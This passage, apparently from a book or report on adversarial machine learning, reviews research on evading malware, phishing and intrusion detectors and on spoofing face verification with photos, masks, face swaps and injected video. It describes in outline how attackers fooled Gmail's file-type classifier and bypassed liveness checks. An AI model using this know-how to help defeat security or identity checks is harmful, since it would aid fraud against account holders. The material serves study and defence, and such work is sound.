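Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Every app that their tool managed to build evaded the detector. That success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis software crashed, and the researchers checked only that the finished apps installed and started on an emulator. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The attack worked equally well against a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Before any attack, the hardened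 version caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while the ordinary version caught 5,330.

It is less clear how much the side effects matter in practice. *PAD* (2023), which proposes a defence for malware detectors, reports preliminary experiments on a refined set of DREBIN features in which side effects did not notably weaken the attacks. It also cites Šrndić and Laskov, who applied the computed change to the file as best they could, accepted that the resulting features would not match exactly, and still evaded anti-malware scanners. Side effects make an attack harder to plan, but an attacker can often still succeed by leaving a margin for them.

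### What phishers do to a page

None of this shows what criminals actually do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples. The detector runs several image classifiers on each web page. One attributes logos to companies, another compares the page's overall look with known pages, and another finds input forms. Together they produce a confidence score. The system classifies clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to human analysts.

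The search covered the 40 domains that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers independently checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had 100, after going through 4,600 screenshots. The detector was uncertain about the rest of those because they were unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

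The 100 pages used these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Most of the tactics interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such tactics for decades. The page must also persuade people, and these tactics allow that because a person in a hurry can still recognise a blurred or cropped logo. The screenshots are on the website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, so anyone can check the classification.

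Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing that looked like the product of a gradient method, but they say they cannot be certain. It is extremely difficult to tell a computed example from an educated guess, and the only sure way would be to ask the attacker. Their sample also leaves out pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, because those would never have reached the analysts. An attacker who computes an example with a good safety margin is aiming for that result. The study is therefore strong evidence about how phishers make a detector unsure, but weaker evidence about what gets through unnoticed.

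Even so, there is a commercial reason to expect simple methods. A single spam post earns so little that spammers have to post in bulk, so their tricks have to work in bulk too. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about malware in a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. In Berlin's view, optimising an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool whose output is so varied that defenders cannot find a common feature and block all of it at once.

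### Counting the cost of an evasion

Research on black-box attacks usually measures an attacker's effort by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues checked this practice against the records of an evasion contest that ran for 42 days from 6 August 2021. Contestants received the HTML code of ten phishing pages and had to change it so that seven detectors gave each page a phishing probability below 0.1, while the page still looked the same in a browser. They could submit any page to the detectors and see the probabilities. The number of successful evasions decided the ranking, and the number of queries broke ties. Four teams evaded every detector with every page.

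| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used little more than half as many queries as the third-placed contestant, but they spent more time than that contestant, who worked alone and finished in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues put the difference in time at a factor of eight, but even if both winners had worked for all 42 days, they would have spent 84 person-days, or seven times as much. They submitted nothing until day 31, and nobody recorded what they did before then. If they started that day, they spent about 24 person-days, twice as much as the third-placed contestant.

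The scoring also changed how people attacked. From day 12, the leaderboard showed that the leader had used 608 queries. The winners said they had first considered copying the detectors with a surrogate model, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that figure. They relied on detailed knowledge of HTML instead. The fourth and last team appears to have automated its search, using thousands of queries and probably little labour. Its method could well be the cheapest of the four against a service that does not limit queries. A query count is a useful measure when the target charges for queries or monitors them, but it leaves out skilled work, which a criminal also has to pay for.

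### Computed attacks on phishing detectors

Phishers may prefer simple tricks, but computed ones could also work. Google's Chrome browser checks pages against a blacklist of addresses, then runs a logistic regression classifier, a linear model that scores a page's address, structure and words. A neural network added later analyzes a screenshot of the page. The network ships with the browser, so anyone can extract it. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) copied it from the memory of Chromium, the open-source edition of Chrome. The stripped-down copy could classify pages but not compute gradients, so they rebuilt it in a form that could do both.

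Chromium shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before classifying it. Miao and colleagues first computed an adversarial version of this shrunken image, then searched for the least noticeable changes to the full-size page that would make it shrink to exactly that version. They placed most of the changed pixels in a transparent, click-through layer over the page and the rest behind the text in the input boxes, so the login form still worked.

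Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had caught, and after the changes it missed all of them. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average. Twenty of the pages also had to get past the logistic regression classifier, so the researchers added invisible words that it associates with harmless pages, much as spammers padded their messages 20 years earlier. The test ran on a local web server with a modified copy of Chromium, because the normal version does not classify local pages. It therefore left out the blacklist, which might still have stopped a page that somebody had reported.

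To test whether people would notice the changes, Miao and colleagues showed 23 computer science students altered and original phishing pages for five seconds each. The students correctly pointed out a changed area in 34% of responses to altered pages and reported nonexistent changes in 33% of responses to originals. Unlike ordinary visitors, the students knew to look for something odd. With two lightweight additions, the classifier caught most of the altered pages.

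Other detectors compare the logos on a page with a list of known brands. If a page shows PayPal's logo but its address does not belong to PayPal, the detector reports it. PhishIntention is one such detector. The papers that introduced it and its predecessor reported that attacks on their neural networks succeeded about 0% of the time once a rounding step inside the networks hid the gradient. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that accounted for the rounding and succeeded 84.1 to 95.6% of the time. They also found that one of the earlier tests had used a faulty implementation of its attack.

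Roh and colleagues then attacked whole systems, including DynaPhish, which adds a Google search for unfamiliar logos. The attacks reduced the share of phishing pages detected to between 3 and 33%. Two of the three attacks require knowledge of the system's internals. The third only masks the logo and requires no such knowledge, so the phishers in the 2022 logs could use it. Slightly blurring the screenshot before the networks processed it made the attacks less successful without reducing performance on ordinary pages.

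### Malware in contests and in production

Malware writers can also evade detectors with simple methods. In a 2020 contest described by Apruzzese and colleagues, some participants submitted malware detectors, and others tried to get 50 malicious Windows programs past them without breaking the programs' malicious functions. Each detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware while flagging at most 1% of harmless files. The best detector combined known malware signatures, machine learning and a check for attackers probing it with repeated queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted against it. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one inside another program.

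Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how Gmail scans attachments. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies a file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Gmail relies partly on Magika to identify the type, a neural network that reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. An attacker who gets Magika to mistake a PDF for something else does not have to fool the PDF scanner. Computing gradients was the easier way to attack Magika.

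Google had published Magika, its file-type classifier, and Gmail was using the same weights, so Nasr and colleagues could mount a fully white-box attack. The attack used the gradient to find the bytes that mattered most, tried new values for them and kept the best change each time. When the files didn't have to open afterwards, changing 5 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. The researchers then allowed changes only where the format tolerates them, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. With that restriction, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and with more changes the attack worked on every file.

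Getting malware through Gmail itself took more preparation, and the 90% figure applies only to fooling Magika. Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise and altered it to evade both Magika and older file-type tools. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. They emailed the file to a second account of their own, and it arrived. It opened normally on Ubuntu, a Linux system, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the ending first. The test was a proof of concept, carried out with Gmail's permission.

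Keeping a newly trained model secret helped only a little. Attacks computed on one surrogate model with different random starting weights still succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, and training more surrogates raised the rate. Google's deployed fix scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. One round preserves enough of the pattern for the network to learn from, which full encryption would not. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Against this defense, an attacker who had trained 512 surrogates with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who obtains the key and weights, or who can make a very large number of queries, could still succeed. An attacker who changes many more bytes could also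 succeed.

### The dispute over network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's network traffic and alerts administrators to anything that looks like an attack. Researchers have published many evasion attacks on such systems. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023, revised March 2026) argue that few of these attacks would work outside a laboratory.

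Most published attacks on network traffic detectors alter the list of features inside the detector, which an outsider cannot reach. Changing the traffic itself is harder than changing the pixels in an image because the features depend on each other. For example, an attacker cannot make a connection last longer while also shortening all the gaps between its packets. Some features, such as the number of packets that come back, depend on the victim's machine. The receiving machine discards a packet with a false length in its header, and changing a packet's content can disable the attack it carries.

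elShehaby and Matrawy's other main objection is that the attacker gets no feedback. The detector's alerts go to administrators, so an outsider cannot query it the way a spammer can test a mail filter. Some papers assume an attacker who has broken in far enough to read the alerts. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could succeed by trial and error, and that the organisation's problem would then be the break-in rather than its classifier.

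elShehaby and Matrawy searched the literature from 2022 onwards and discuss three attacks that come close to being practical. In the first, infected computers add between 1 and 100 random bytes to their packets. This requires no knowledge of the detector, but the padding can also make the traffic easier to detect. The second infers the detector's behaviour from response times, processor load and dropped packets, all of which also vary for unrelated reasons. The third trains surrogate models on traffic captured by infected machines, then adjusts the duration, packet count and size of the attacker's own connections. In the published test of this attack, the attacker had half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that all three attacks could be dangerous, a milder position than their title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues, who are equally critical of unrealistic research,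 praise another attack that changes live traffic without knowing which packets will come next.

elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that a detector which keeps learning is a moving target. They trained three detectors on a public dataset of simulated attacks and retrained them daily, mixing in data from earlier days. White-box gradient attacks on the current version caused large drops in accuracy. The same attacks, computed on that version and used a day later, left all three detectors more than 90% accurate, although the retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

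This result is useful for an operator who retrains anyway, but it assumes an attacker who targets only the previous day's model. The Gmail study tested a stronger attacker. Changing the model's weights also weakened attacks computed on a single model there, but the attacker regained most of the lost effectiveness by computing each example against several models at once. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test such an attacker, so their experiment does not show how long daily retraining would protect against one.

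## How face and voice verification decides and where it can be fooled

Face and voice verification checks whether people are who they claim to be by comparing a new image or recording with one stored earlier. An impostor has to get past both the matcher, which scores how similar the two samples are, and liveness detection, which decides whether the new sample comes from a live person at the camera or microphone. Spoofing means passing the check with a copied, imitated or synthetic trait. Researchers commonly count it as an evasion attack, although in some spoofs the matcher scores the similarity correctly.

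### One attempt, from enrolment to decision

At enrolment, the system records a person's face or voice and stores a reference for later comparisons. The reference can be the image itself (as on a passport chip), a template (a set of numbers computed from the image), or a statistical model of a speaker's voice. These forms come from the international definitions reproduced in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that certifies login technology. A person who opens an account remotely has usually never enrolled with that company, so the photograph on an identity document serves as the reference and a selfie as the new sample.

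Later, when somebody claims to be the enrolled person, the camera or microphone captures a new sample. Liveness detection examines the sample for signs of a spoof, such as the edge of a printed photo or the texture of a screen, and compares the resulting score with its own threshold. Some systems do this before matching and others alongside it, but the attempt has to pass both liveness detection and matching.

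For matching, a neural network converts the sample into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two samples from the same person give vectors pointing in similar directions, while samples from different people give vectors that point in different ones. Enrolling a new user does not change the network. The system runs it once on the enrolment sample and stores the result as the template. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the template u and the new vector v:

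s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the vectors have only two entries and the template is (3, 4). A new sample with the vector (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with the vector (5, 0) scores 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the first sample and rejects the second.

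The threshold is necessary because two samples from one person are never identical. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for logging in to its services, explain that sensors are noisy and people hold their heads differently. Operators usually set the threshold high because a genuine user who fails can try again or log in another way.

Verification compares the new sample with one reference, while identification searches a whole database for the person without a claimed name, which makes a false match much more likely. If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given template, a search through 10,000 templates will produce at least one false match about 63% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent.

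The two tasks also attract different attackers. An impersonator wants a high score against one particular template, perhaps to get into a bank account. A person who wants to avoid being matched to a casino's list of banned players, or to enrol again under another name, needs a low score against every template that could identify them. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST test of liveness detection, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) call hiding one's identity "evasion", but in machine-learning security the word also covers impersonation. Ngan and colleagues note that anyone who successfully impersonates someone else also hides their own identity, so they used their impersonation attacks in both parts of the test.

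### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can interfere at any stage from the camera or microphone to the final decision. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 identifies nine points of attack on a biometric system, but covers in detail only presentation attacks, which happen at the sensor. In these attacks, the attacker shows something to the camera or plays something to the microphone. Common examples are printed photographs, videos on a tablet and silicone masks.

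In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into the system behind the sensor. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, defines this as replacing the captured sample with another before the system extracts features from it. It distinguishes the injection method, which is the way into the data stream, from the instrument, which is the false sample. Methods include a virtual camera, which is a program that other software treats as a real camera, and a hook, which intercepts a program's function calls and changes their results. A deepfake video is an instrument, which an attacker can send through either. An operator may therefore be able to recognise the fake video without knowing how it arrived, or block the virtual camera without examining the video.

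Remote verification makes injection easier because the camera belongs to the person being verified. In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, a study from Amazon's cloud division, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that the operating system cannot confirm that a video comes from a real camera if the attacker controls the device. They list three kinds of injected content: deepfakes, images with adversarial perturbations, and genuine recordings of the victim. An attacker could also take over the software that processes the sample or overwrite the result. Xu and colleagues rate presentation attacks and injected deepfakes as highly likely, injected recordings as moderately likely and the rest as unlikely. These ratings are judgements based on the access each attack requires, not counts of real incidents.

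Adversarial examples are also easier to use when injected than when shown to a camera, because an injected image can reach the software with the pixel values the attacker computed, as long as later compression or resizing does not change them too much.

Better liveness detection can encourage injection attacks. Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs told an industry meeting that the best systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera, according to the trade news site Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. Standards have developed slowly. In February 2025, Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reported that the standards body ISO had set up a joint group of biometrics and information-security experts because injection involves both fields. The international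 standard was still in development in July 2026, and CEN's document was the only formal specification in operation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

### Four error rates

The matcher and liveness detection each make two kinds of error:

| Rate | Component | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Matcher | Share of comparisons between different people that it accepts as a match |
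| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Matcher | Share of comparisons between samples of the same person that it rejects |
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Liveness detection | Share of spoofs that it accepts as genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Liveness detection | Share of genuine samples that it rejects as spoofs |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines APCER and BPCER. Ngan and colleagues reported APCER separately for each type of spoof, which matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector stops every printed photo and misses every mask. In a test with 95 photos and 5 masks, its average APCER is 5%, but an attacker with a mask will always get past it.

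Moving a component's threshold reduces one of its error rates and increases the other. Ngan and colleagues therefore compared detectors at two settings. In the first, they fixed BPCER at 1% and measured how many spoofs got through. This setting suits an automatic border gate, where spoofs are rare and delays are disruptive. In the second, they fixed APCER at 1% and measured how many genuine users the detector turned away, which suits access to a bank account.

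Vendors can truthfully advertise a very low false match rate for a system that a photograph would fool. Testers measure the rate by comparing one person's sample with another person's reference. This simulates a zero-effort impostor, who claims to be someone else but presents their own face or voice. According to definitions reproduced by the FIDO Alliance, such comparisons do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors attack it. NIST also says the false match rate does not account for active impersonation.

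A good copy of a victim's face or voice gets a score that a stranger's almost never gets. If the copy is perfect, its scores vary in the same way as the victim's own, so the matcher accepts it as often as it accepts the victim. A matcher that wrongly rejects 5% of genuine samples (its false non-match rate) therefore accepts a perfect copy 95% of the time, whether strangers match once in a thousand attempts or once in a million. Improving the matcher so that it rejects only 1% of genuine samples raises the copy's success rate to 99%. Raising the threshold stops more perfect copies, but it also rejects genuine users at the same rate.

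Verification cannot realistically rely on keeping the face or voice secret. NIST notes that anyone can photograph a face, often without consent, and that many photos of faces are already online. In 2001 the computer security researcher Denning argued that "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts" (quoted in slides by CITeR, a US biometrics research centre, 2025).

NIST sets separate limits for strangers and spoofs. A system must have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for zero-effort impostors, meaning strangers who make no attempt to imitate the user. It should also accept fewer than 7% of spoofs, where an accepted spoof is one that passes both liveness detection and the matcher. This rate is called the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). A system at both limits would accept a spoof 700 times as often as a stranger. NIST therefore allows biometrics only with a physical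 device that the user possesses, requires liveness detection for faces, and does not allow voice comparison.

Suppose a service receives 100 spoofs. With an APCER of 5%, liveness detection accepts 5 of them. If the matcher accepts 90% of those, 4.5 spoofs get through on average, so the IAPAR is 4.5%, within NIST's recommended limit. Without liveness detection, a matcher that accepted 90% of all the spoofs would let 90 through. For the IAPAR calculation, the matcher's acceptance rate has to be measured on spoofs that passed liveness detection, since these may well be better copies than the ones it caught.

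The other 9,900 attempts come from genuine users. With a BPCER of 2%, liveness detection rejects 198 of them, and the matcher will reject some of the rest. Of the 293 attempts that liveness detection rejects, 95, or about a third, are spoofs. If the service received 1 spoof per 10,000 attempts instead of 100, liveness detection would reject about 200 genuine users for each spoof it stopped.

A stricter threshold might reduce APCER to 1% but raise BPCER to 10%. An average of 0.9 spoofs would get through instead of 4.5, but 990 genuine users would be turned away instead of 198. That is 220 more rejected users for each additional spoof stopped. A bank might accept this for large transfers but would be unlikely to accept it for every login.

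A low IAPAR alone can also be misleading, because a system that rejects everybody has an IAPAR of zero. The 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 30107-3 emphasizes a measure that combines accepted spoofs with rejected genuine users (Biometric Update, *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*).

### Whether spoofing is evasion

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) applied the 2006 taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues to attacks on a spam filter and a biometric system. Under this taxonomy, the two attacks differed only in their choice of target. The spammer wants as many messages as possible to get through, while the impostor wants to pass as one particular person. Because neither attack touches the training data, the paper called both "exploratory", the older term for what is now called evasion.

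Their biometric system combined a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. A final classifier received the two similarity scores as its features and accepted a user when

p(face score, fingerprint score | genuine) / p(face score, fingerprint score | impostor) ≥ t

The top of the fraction is how likely these two scores are for a genuine user, the bottom is how likely they are for an impostor, and t is the threshold. Spoofing a fingerprint changes one feature of this classifier, much as adding a word changes one feature of a spam filter. The attacker in the test knew whom to impersonate and which traits the system used, but knew nothing about the formula and got no feedback.

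Biggio and colleagues tested the common belief that a system combining face and fingerprint verification resists spoofing because an attacker would have to copy both traits. They used a public set of scores from 517 people, containing 517 genuine comparisons and 266,772 between different people. They fitted the classifier to 80% of the data and attacked it with the rest. To simulate an attack, they assumed a perfect copy of one trait and replaced the impostor's score for that trait with a genuine user's score, without making any fake faces or fingers.

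The system's threshold accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors. At that threshold, an impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face had a 10% chance of being accepted, and one with a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint had about a 70% chance.

One copied trait can be enough to fool a system that combines face and fingerprint scores. Biggio and colleagues treated the two scores as independent, so the classifier multiplies a likelihood ratio for the face by one for the fingerprint. Suppose the copied fingerprint gets a score that is 10,000 times as likely for a genuine user as for an impostor, while the attacker's own face gets a score that is 100 times as likely for an impostor. The product is 10,000/100 = 100, so the system accepts the attacker if its threshold t is 100 or lower. Requiring each score to pass its own threshold would block this attack but reject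 more genuine users.

*Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* also combined face and fingerprint recognition and found that false acceptances rose sharply when an attacker spoofed either trait. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) used data from real spoofing attacks. It confirmed that spoofing one trait can defeat a combined system, but found that assuming perfect copies can be too pessimistic. The 10% and 70% figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

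Classing spoofing as evasion makes sense if the whole system counts as one classifier with two categories, genuine user and impostor. Any spoof that gets through is then a misclassification. Taken separately, the components fail in different ways:

| Attack | Does the sample show the account holder? | Is a live person at the sensor? | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the account holder on a tablet | Yes | The attacker, but not the person shown | Liveness detection |
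| Attacker wearing printed adversarial glasses | No | Yes | Matcher |
| Injected genuine video of the account holder | Yes | Not necessarily | The assumption that the data came from the sensor |

The matcher's result for the video on the tablet is arguably correct, because the video does show the account holder. The same is true of a recorded voice. The error occurs in liveness detection, which is usually a trained classifier too, so this is an evasion attack on that classifier. If the system has no liveness detection, no component has misclassified anything, because the designers left out a check on whether the account holder was present.

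The printed glasses fool the matcher rather than the liveness detector, which can correctly classify the attacker as a live person. The matcher gives a high score to two people whom no observer would confuse. This is evasion in the same sense as the attacks on image classifiers, with the attacker's altered face as the adversarial example.

A silicone mask of the account holder is harder to detect because the wearer is alive and in front of the camera, so a pulse or a blink proves little. Liveness detection has to establish that the face in the picture is the wearer's own. If the mask passes that check, liveness detection has failed, but the matcher may again have correctly found that the face resembles the account holder's.

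An injected recording is the hardest attack to call evasion, because it exploits a gap in the system's security and does not require an error by the classifier. Xu and colleagues note that a genuine recording, fed directly into the system, has none of the artefacts that a detector looks for. It has no screen texture, paper edge or trace of a face swap. If the file is identical to what the camera would have sent if the victim were present, a classifier that sees only the file must give the same answer in both cases, however it is trained. The system needs other information, such as proof that the data came from a trusted camera or a response to a request made seconds earlier. An injected deepfake is different, because it may contain traces that a better classifier could detect.

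NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats evasion as an attack on the whole system. Its real-world examples include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a verification company, in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. The taxonomy also includes a New Jersey man who, according to prosecutors, got fake driving licences past ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. If the licences carried his own photograph in those wigs, the matcher correctly matched his face to the picture and liveness detection correctly found a live person. The document check would then have failed, so the case would not be an evasion of face recognition.

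## Spoofing face verification

A good copy of the account holder's face will usually satisfy the matcher, so most face spoofs succeed or fail at liveness detection. A passive liveness check only analyses the picture or video it receives, while an active one also requires the user to do something, such as turn their head. Both kinds can detect a printed photo more easily than a face swap that follows the attacker's own movements, because the photo has almost none of the features that distinguish a live face and the swap reproduces nearly all of them.

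### What liveness detection measures

Paper and screens differ from skin in surface texture, which software can measure. One long-standing method, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and records a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each that is darker. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours have 105, 98, 110, 90, 100, 101, 95 and 120, the pattern is 10101101. Brightening every pixel by 20 does not change the pattern. The software counts how often each of the 256 possible patterns occurs, and a classifier learns which counts are typical of skin. *From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among those that reveal paper and mask materials.

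When a camera records a face shown on a screen, the image can contain moiré bands, because the screen and the camera sensor are both regular grids of pixels. If the screen's grid repeats 0.95 times per sensor pixel, the sensor records a false pattern that repeats 0.05 times per pixel, or one band every 20 pixels. These bands can be too faint to notice on a face, but they show up as peaks when software breaks the picture down into frequencies. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) also mentions differences in how light reflects off a rounded face and a flat copy.

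Depth is harder to fake with a flat object. If a phone moves sideways, a nose tip 40 cm away shifts 25% farther across the picture than an ear 50 cm away, whereas all parts of a flat photo shift together. Some phones measure depth directly, for instance by timing how long light takes to return from the face. For phones without such a sensor, developers can train a network to estimate a depth map from an ordinary picture. The correct answer in training is a face-shaped map for live people and a flat one for photos and screens.

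People also blink involuntarily, and their skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Some detectors check video for this pulse, which *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes as absent from prints and replayed videos.

Active checks set a challenge that the attacker cannot know in advance. The system may ask for a random series of head turns and expressions, each within a time limit. It may also flash a random sequence of colours on the phone's screen while the camera records. A face in front of the phone reflects those colours in the right order, but an old recording shows only the light that fell on the face when it was filmed.

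### Photographs and replayed videos

A printed photo cannot blink or follow an instruction, and a video on a tablet can show blinking but is still flat and cannot respond to a new request. Both should be easy to catch, and the best passive software does catch them. In the 2023 NIST test, Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 spoof attempts and 21,000 genuine samples, mostly still pictures. NIST kept the samples on its own computers. With thresholds set to reject 1% of genuine pictures, four algorithms each missed none of the 1,417 pictures of printed photos and tablets.

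Most of those pictures showed the edges of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in until only the copied face was visible, error rates rose for every algorithm, some steeply. The best one still missed only 0.5%. Some of the software had evidently relied on the hands and edges, which an attacker can keep out of the picture.

Lighting can also make a printed photo harder to detect. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, lit printed portraits with coloured light. Their algorithm chose the colour by trying candidates on a simulated picture, using only the liveness detector's decision to accept or reject it. A colour consists of three numbers, so this search is far smaller than one over every pixel. More than 96% of the physical attempts got past the liveness detector, and 88%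 got past the whole system, which also checked picture quality and matched the face. The matcher rejected few of the photos that had passed the first two checks.

Cao and colleagues did not focus on newer detectors designed to cope with unfamiliar conditions, so the 96% may not apply to them. The people they surveyed in the industry considered visible attacks that are easy to carry out more dangerous than imperceptible ones that take expertise to compute. At an unattended door, for example, nobody would notice the odd colour of the light.

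### Masks

A mask has depth, and its wearer can turn and nod on request, so a detector has to rely mainly on the material, along with the edges around the eyes and mouth. In the NIST test, the best algorithm detected all 207 pictures of flexible silicone masks while rejecting 1% of genuine pictures. The sample is small, so even if every picture were independent, a true miss rate of up to about 1.4% would be consistent with the result.

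Spoofs made of unfamiliar materials are a harder test for liveness detectors. Manasa and colleagues bought 28 masks made of stretchable nylon, each printed with a photograph of a face, and had 25 people record selfie videos while wearing them. They then ran five published liveness detectors, trained on other kinds of spoof, on frames from these videos and from videos of 100 people without masks. At the threshold where APCER equals BPCER, the best detector misclassified 2% of both the masked and the unmasked frames, and the worst misclassified 17% of both.

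Manasa and colleagues tested four ready-made versions of each detector, with each version trained on a different three of four public datasets. The detector with the worst average also varied widely across its four versions, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points in its error rates. The same design was evidently tolerable with some training data and very poor with the rest. The volunteers also wore the masks on the back of the head. The best detector for masks worn on the face did worse on these, with its error rate rising from 2% to 6%, even though they should have been easier to detect without a nose or chin to give the printed face its shape.

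### Live face swaps and injected video

A face-swap program replaces the face in a video with somebody else's while keeping the original movements and expression. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the usual scenario. The attacker has an identity document with the victim's photo, generates a video of that face in real time and submits it to a remote identity check.

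*Virtual camera detection* (2025) distinguishes two ways of injecting video through a virtual camera. In the simpler one, the attacker submits prepared images or video of the victim, which cannot respond to a random request. In the other, a real camera films the attacker and software swaps in the victim's face before passing the video on, so when the attacker turns or smiles on request, the victim's face does the same. The only signs of a swap that a detector can look for are faults in the synthesis, such as flicker, a seam where the victim's face meets the attacker's head, or an identity that drifts when the head turns far to the side.

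Checking that the user performed the right action is not enough to prevent spoofing. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, summarises LiveBugger, a study of commercial liveness services. The study found that leading services often gave more weight to whether the action was correct than to whether the video was authentic, and that attackers could bypass them at high rates.

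Prompted actions can still help if they cause visible errors in the synthesized face. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which one of two public face-swap programs replaced their faces with another person's. In each session, they held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine actions in random order. An existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on output from either program scored the video.

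Firc and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher deepfake score than a randomly chosen genuine session. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores over all the actions. Individual actions differed a good deal:

| Requested action | AUC, program A | AUC, program B |
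|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions combined | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face made program B harder to detect. The program treats objects in front of the face separately, which may explain the drop in detection, but Firc and colleagues did not test it without that function. The study had only six volunteers, and this drop was the only difference in the table whose confidence interval excluded zero. It suggests that asking people to cover their face, which exposed face swaps a few years ago, may not expose current ones.

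The complete system, which combined detector scores with checks on the actions, missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. Missing 2 of 72 is consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. These counts also exclude sessions that ran out of time, so they cover only attackers and users who completed every action.

Swapping faces takes time, so a slow response is another sign of spoofing. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to pass each action check, compared with 4.0 seconds with program A and 3.6 with program B. Average response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, which is too low to rely on. A faster computer would presumably reduce the difference in response times.

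### Printed eyeglass frames

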